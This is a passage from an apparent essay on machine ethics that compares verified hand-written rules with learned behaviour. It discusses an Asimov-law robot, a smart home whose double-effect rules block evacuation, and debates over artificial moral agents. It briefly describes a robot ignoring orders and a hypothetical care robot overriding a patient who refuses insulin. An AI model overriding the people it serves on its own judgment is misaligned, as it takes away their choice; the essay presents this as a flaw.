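For a small network whose inputs are facts, a verifier could search for any input on which the network and the rules disagree. If it proved none exists, everything engineers had proved about the rules would also hold for the network. For larger networks, engineers may have to rely on tests. If the network and the rules agree on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the zero-failure bound limits the disagreement rate to about one in 1,000 inputs, but only for inputs like those in the sample.

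## Do hand-written ethical rules avoid the problem?

If nobody can check learned ethics well enough for a critical system, the obvious alternative is to write the ethics by hand. A hospital's staff, patients and lawyers can read, debate and approve a written rule before a robot goes into use. Charisi and colleagues add that the chosen theory stays fixed while the machine is in use, so engineers can verify the same rules that will run on the ward. Dennis and Fisher reject the stronger claim that once the people concerned have approved the written values, the system is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification.

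In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue for written rules on the grounds that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which principles it applies and can predict how it will apply them. They contrast such a robot with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to what Twitter users wrote to it. Users got it to make sexist and racist remarks that its programmers hadn't predicted.

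### A verified robot that obeys Asimov

A robot that ranks its tasks by Asimov's three laws is a good test of hand-written rules. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues present its controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, 2019).

One experiment put two small humanoid robots in an arena with a "dangerous" object and a safe one. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know about the danger. The other predicted the result of each task open to it. If every task would leave the "human" too close to danger, it added three more tasks, each of which was to step into the "human's" path at a different point. It compared the tasks first on the "human's" distance from danger, then on how well they carried out any order it had been given, and then on its own distance from danger.

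The robot walked up to the dangerous object when ordered to. When the "human" was heading there too, the robot ignored the order and blocked the way. Once the human had stopped, it went to the dangerous object as instructed.

For any two tasks, each law can favour the first, the second or neither. The three laws therefore give 3³ = 27 combinations, before any tie-breaking rules, and the model checker proved one property for each law in under a minute. Three tasks form three pairs, which give 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and the researchers stopped the checker after a week. Many of these combinations are impossible because they imply that task A leaves the human safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. With such cases excluded, each proof took about three days and covered 1.7 million states. Bremner and colleagues justify the exclusion with informal proofs about distances in the real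 world.

However, the robot chose among five tasks in the rescue trials, and the proofs only cover choices among at most three. The proofs also don't cover whether the robot had a good task to choose from, because a separate planner uses a rule of thumb to supply the rescue tasks.

The published formulas show how much people can miss when they read formal rules. Bremner and colleagues print one formula for each law with an explanation in English, and two of the three formulas don't match their explanations. By their own definition of the symbols, the formula for the First Law requires that the chosen task never be safer for the human than the alternative. The formula for the Third Law swaps the human's danger with the robot's, so it applies only when the robot has chosen the task that is more dangerous for the human. A working program never does this, so a checker would find the formula satisfied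 however the robot treated its own safety. Both errors are probably slips in the write-up, since a checker would have rejected the first formula as printed.

Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws only as a test code, since nobody agrees on what code a robot should follow. They point out that the laws can't settle a case in which two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Some ethical choices are also in numbers set outside the laws. In most of the trials, the robot treated a person as in danger if they were within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object. In the last trial, the researchers reduced this distance to 1 metre and added a rule favouring arriving early and waiting, and the robot intervened much closer to the danger. The proofs hold either way, because they take the result of each comparison as given.

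A care robot running this program would have to override any clear-headed patient who refused insulin, because its laws put preventing harm before obeying the patient, and the proof would confirm that it had applied those laws correctly.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Asimov's laws come from fiction, so it isn't surprising that they make a poor code. Dennis and Fisher give an example that uses a respected theory, the principle of double effect. It comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad effects, such as giving a dying patient a painkiller that may shorten her life. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

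1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended effects is bad.
3. At least one intended effect is good.
4. No bad effect is the means to a good one.
5. The total value of its effects is positive.

They applied this to a smart home that can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People leave the house only if there is an evacuation attempt and they can see. Their safety has a value of +10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity. The program treats one effect as the means to another if the second would not have happened without the first.

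These are the house's options when a fire starts at night:

| Action | What happens | Total value | Main reason the theory forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in the burning house | 0 | It does no good |
| Lights only | People can see, but there is no evacuation | −1 | It does more harm than good |
| Evacuation only | People can't see to get out | 0 | It does no good |
| Both | People get out | +9 | A bad effect (the lights being on) is the means to their safety |

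Dennis and Fisher had meant the house to turn on the lights and get everyone out, but it made no attempt to evacuate. Giving safety a value of ten million wouldn't help, because the fourth condition depends only on whether an effect is bad, not how bad it is. If we apply the conditions strictly, the theory also forbids doing nothing, but a house with no permitted action does nothing anyway. A fire drill at noon wouldn't reveal this conflict, because people could see without the lights.

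The researchers who built the system couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and using electricity would be a side effect instead of a means. This seems reasonable for lights, but it raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, because the same reasoning could excuse what the principle is supposed to forbid. Someone who pushed a man in front of a runaway tram could claim that the man's body was the means of stopping it and his death only a further consequence.

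The repair may not be enough for the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published. That model lists people leaving the house as the intended effect of an evacuation, but gives a positive value only to their safety. If the values it leaves out are zero, the evacuation has no good intended effect and fails the third condition, even at noon. Someone would then also have to list safety as an intended effect.

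So a program can correctly apply a theory that people have approved and still do something terrible. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem, since each line looks like common sense. An engineer could find the fault by checking the model, under every combination of background facts, against a separate requirement that the house attempt an evacuation whenever there is a fire. This check would be quick for such a small model, but somebody has to write the requirement first.

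One clear advantage of the written rules was that Dennis and Fisher could trace the failure to one condition and one number. A network trained mostly on daytime evacuations might also fail at night, but its engineers could not trace that failure to a specific condition or number.

### The case for machines that learn

In *Raising Ethical Machines*, Kaas argues that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited and that reinforcement learning doesn't have the same problems. One problem he names is rigidity, "an inability to act in situations that were not explicitly accounted for". The smart home at night fits this description.

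Kaas also gives the example of a robot that cares for old people or children and causes harm by recharging at the wrong time. A programmer might write "recharge when the battery falls below 20%" without thinking of it as an ethical rule. If the battery reaches that level in the evening, when a patient needs her insulin, the robot will be charging instead of giving it to her. A robot that lost reward for every missed dose could learn to recharge in the afternoon, even if nobody had foreseen the clash. *Raising good robots* (Rini, 2017) compares teaching morals to robots with raising children.

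Defenders of learning also point out that moral terms depend on context. An injection hurts, but a nurse doesn't count it as harm. Charisi and colleagues say that programmers have to restrict such a term to one clear interpretation because they can't list every possible meaning. Even simple wording can be unclear. They describe a planned German policy for driverless cars under which property damage "takes always precedence over personal injury". People will understand that a car should hit a fence to avoid a pedestrian, but taken literally, the words could mean that the fence matters more.

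Principles also conflict. Alaieri and Vellino note that a robot told to keep its promises and never deceive may be unable to do both if it has promised to keep a secret. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* cites a deeper objection from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that no general principle can fully capture how the morally relevant features of a situation interact. If he is right, adding exceptions to a rule will never make it complete.

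People can't write down everything an expert Go player knows either, but programs have learned to play Go extremely well. Formosa and Ryan suggest in *Making Moral Machines* that something similar may happen with morality.

These arguments show that written rules have serious limits, but they are weaker as evidence that learning avoids them. The robot learned when to recharge only because somebody had decided to penalise missed doses. If nobody had thought to penalise leaving a frightened patient alone, it might have learned to recharge then. Designers who use learning don't have to foresee every situation, but they still have to foresee what matters. Go is easier in this respect because its rules determine who has won.

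Dancy's objection also applies to systems that learn. The *Pluralist Hybrid Model* paper acknowledges that a future case may depend on a feature that was missing from the training data. A network trained on a thousand refusals could miss the new feature just as a rule could.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) makes the opposite argument, that machines with learned principles can't be moral agents because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision. He relies on Turing's result about programs that may never finish. Like Jilk's theorem, that result gives no reason to single out learning. A program that reasons from written rules may even be more likely to get stuck than a trained network of fixed size. Charisi and colleagues warn that the more a formal language can express, the more computation it takes to reason in it.

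### Are predictable mistakes better?

People who accept that written rules will sometimes fail can still prefer them because their failures are easier to foresee. Suppose a written rule mishandles 3 refusals in every 1,000, all from patients with dementia, and a network mishandles 1 in 1,000 with no pattern that anyone can find. The hospital can have nurses handle all refusals by patients with dementia and use the robot for the rest. The rule then makes almost no mistakes, while the network still mishandles 1 in 1,000. If the network's rate were one in a million, though, the hospital might sensibly choose the network.

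This advantage depends on somebody finding the pattern. The smart home's failure was foreseeable, but the experts who wrote its model didn't foresee it. Written rules also have to be applied to facts, and if learned perception supplies those facts, some of the system's mistakes will be as hard to predict as a network's.

Written rules also make it clearer who is responsible. Alaieri and Vellino say that designers and owners are responsible for rules that designers wrote, but that when a robot learns its rules from experience, more of the responsibility shifts to the robot. Holding a robot responsible would do little for an injured patient, since a robot can't pay compensation. They also cite people who would always hold a human responsible, partly because a designer who could blame the machine would have less reason to make it safe.

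### Do these machines need ethics at all?

Another response is to keep moral decisions away from machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that a machine can work in a morally important setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. The operator sees the estimate and decides what to do.

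Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that machine ethicists often reduce ethics to safety. Lawnmowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, and nobody calls these devices moral. If a machine's behaviour is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it. Nobody knows what move the Go program AlphaGo will make next, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. They conclude that companies should not develop artificial moral agents for sale until machine ethicists have given good reasons for building them.

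The smart home example supports their view. A simple circuit that turned on the lights and sounded an alarm whenever it detected a fire would have worked better than a program that applied the principle of double effect.

The care robot is a harder case. The hospital could replace it with a drawer that alerts the nurses whenever a patient misses a dose, and leave every decision to them. But the nurses would hear about every skipped vitamin tablet, whatever the patient wanted. A machine that does no moral reasoning can still put one value above another, because its designers made that choice for every case in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that this is better than letting a machine choose, since people made the choice and can change it.

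Formosa and Ryan defend building moral machines. They answer the worry that people will never agree on one ethical theory by saying that people agree on a good deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong. Broad agreement also exists on the laws of war and the principles of bioethics. They would rather ask which machines should make moral decisions, in what settings and for what purposes, than accept or reject all of them together. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they would restrict the machine to a narrow setting, but the two sides disagree about whether it should make moral judgements there.

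Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists, also replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They don't all accept the six reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack, but they agree that the scientific study of such machines has considerable value. This doesn't really answer the critique, which objects to commercial products. Winfield, who helped build the Asimov robot, goes further in *Ethical robots*. He thinks people should try to build ethical robots because the benefits far outweigh the hazards. One hazard he considers is that people might come to think such a robot deserves rights.

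### What can people decide when a machine has to act fast?

Corti can leave the decision to the operator because an emergency call allows time for a person to decide. The care robot can usually wait too, since a nurse can arrive within minutes if a patient refuses insulin, but a car about to hit somebody has no time to wait for a human decision.

Even a program may be too slow for a fast machine. The Asimov robot reconsiders its options about once a second. It walks at 4 centimetres per second, so it hardly moves between decisions, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 14 metres in that time. Faster computers would help, but designers of fast machines may still have to work out many of the answers beforehand and store them as simple rules.

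People therefore have to make most of the moral decisions before the machine is in use. They can choose which values have priority, how close to danger a person may get, and what the machine does when its rules forbid every option. For the smart home, that last choice would have mattered more than the theory. People can also give the machine more time. A city that makes driverless cars go slowly near schools has made a moral decision about speed, and the cars then face fewer emergencies.

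After an incident, people can review what the machine did. The Asimov robot has an "ethical black box" that records the options it evaluated, how it scored them and which rule it applied. A similar log would also help explain incidents such as the school-bus violations.

In his doctoral thesis, *Implementing machine ethics* (2022), Kaas warns of "moral complacency" about machines that people use where considered human judgement is needed. He defends learning, but the warning applies equally to written rules. A committee that has approved a page of sensible rules may feel that its work is done. The fault would have appeared in the smart home's records only after a fire at night.
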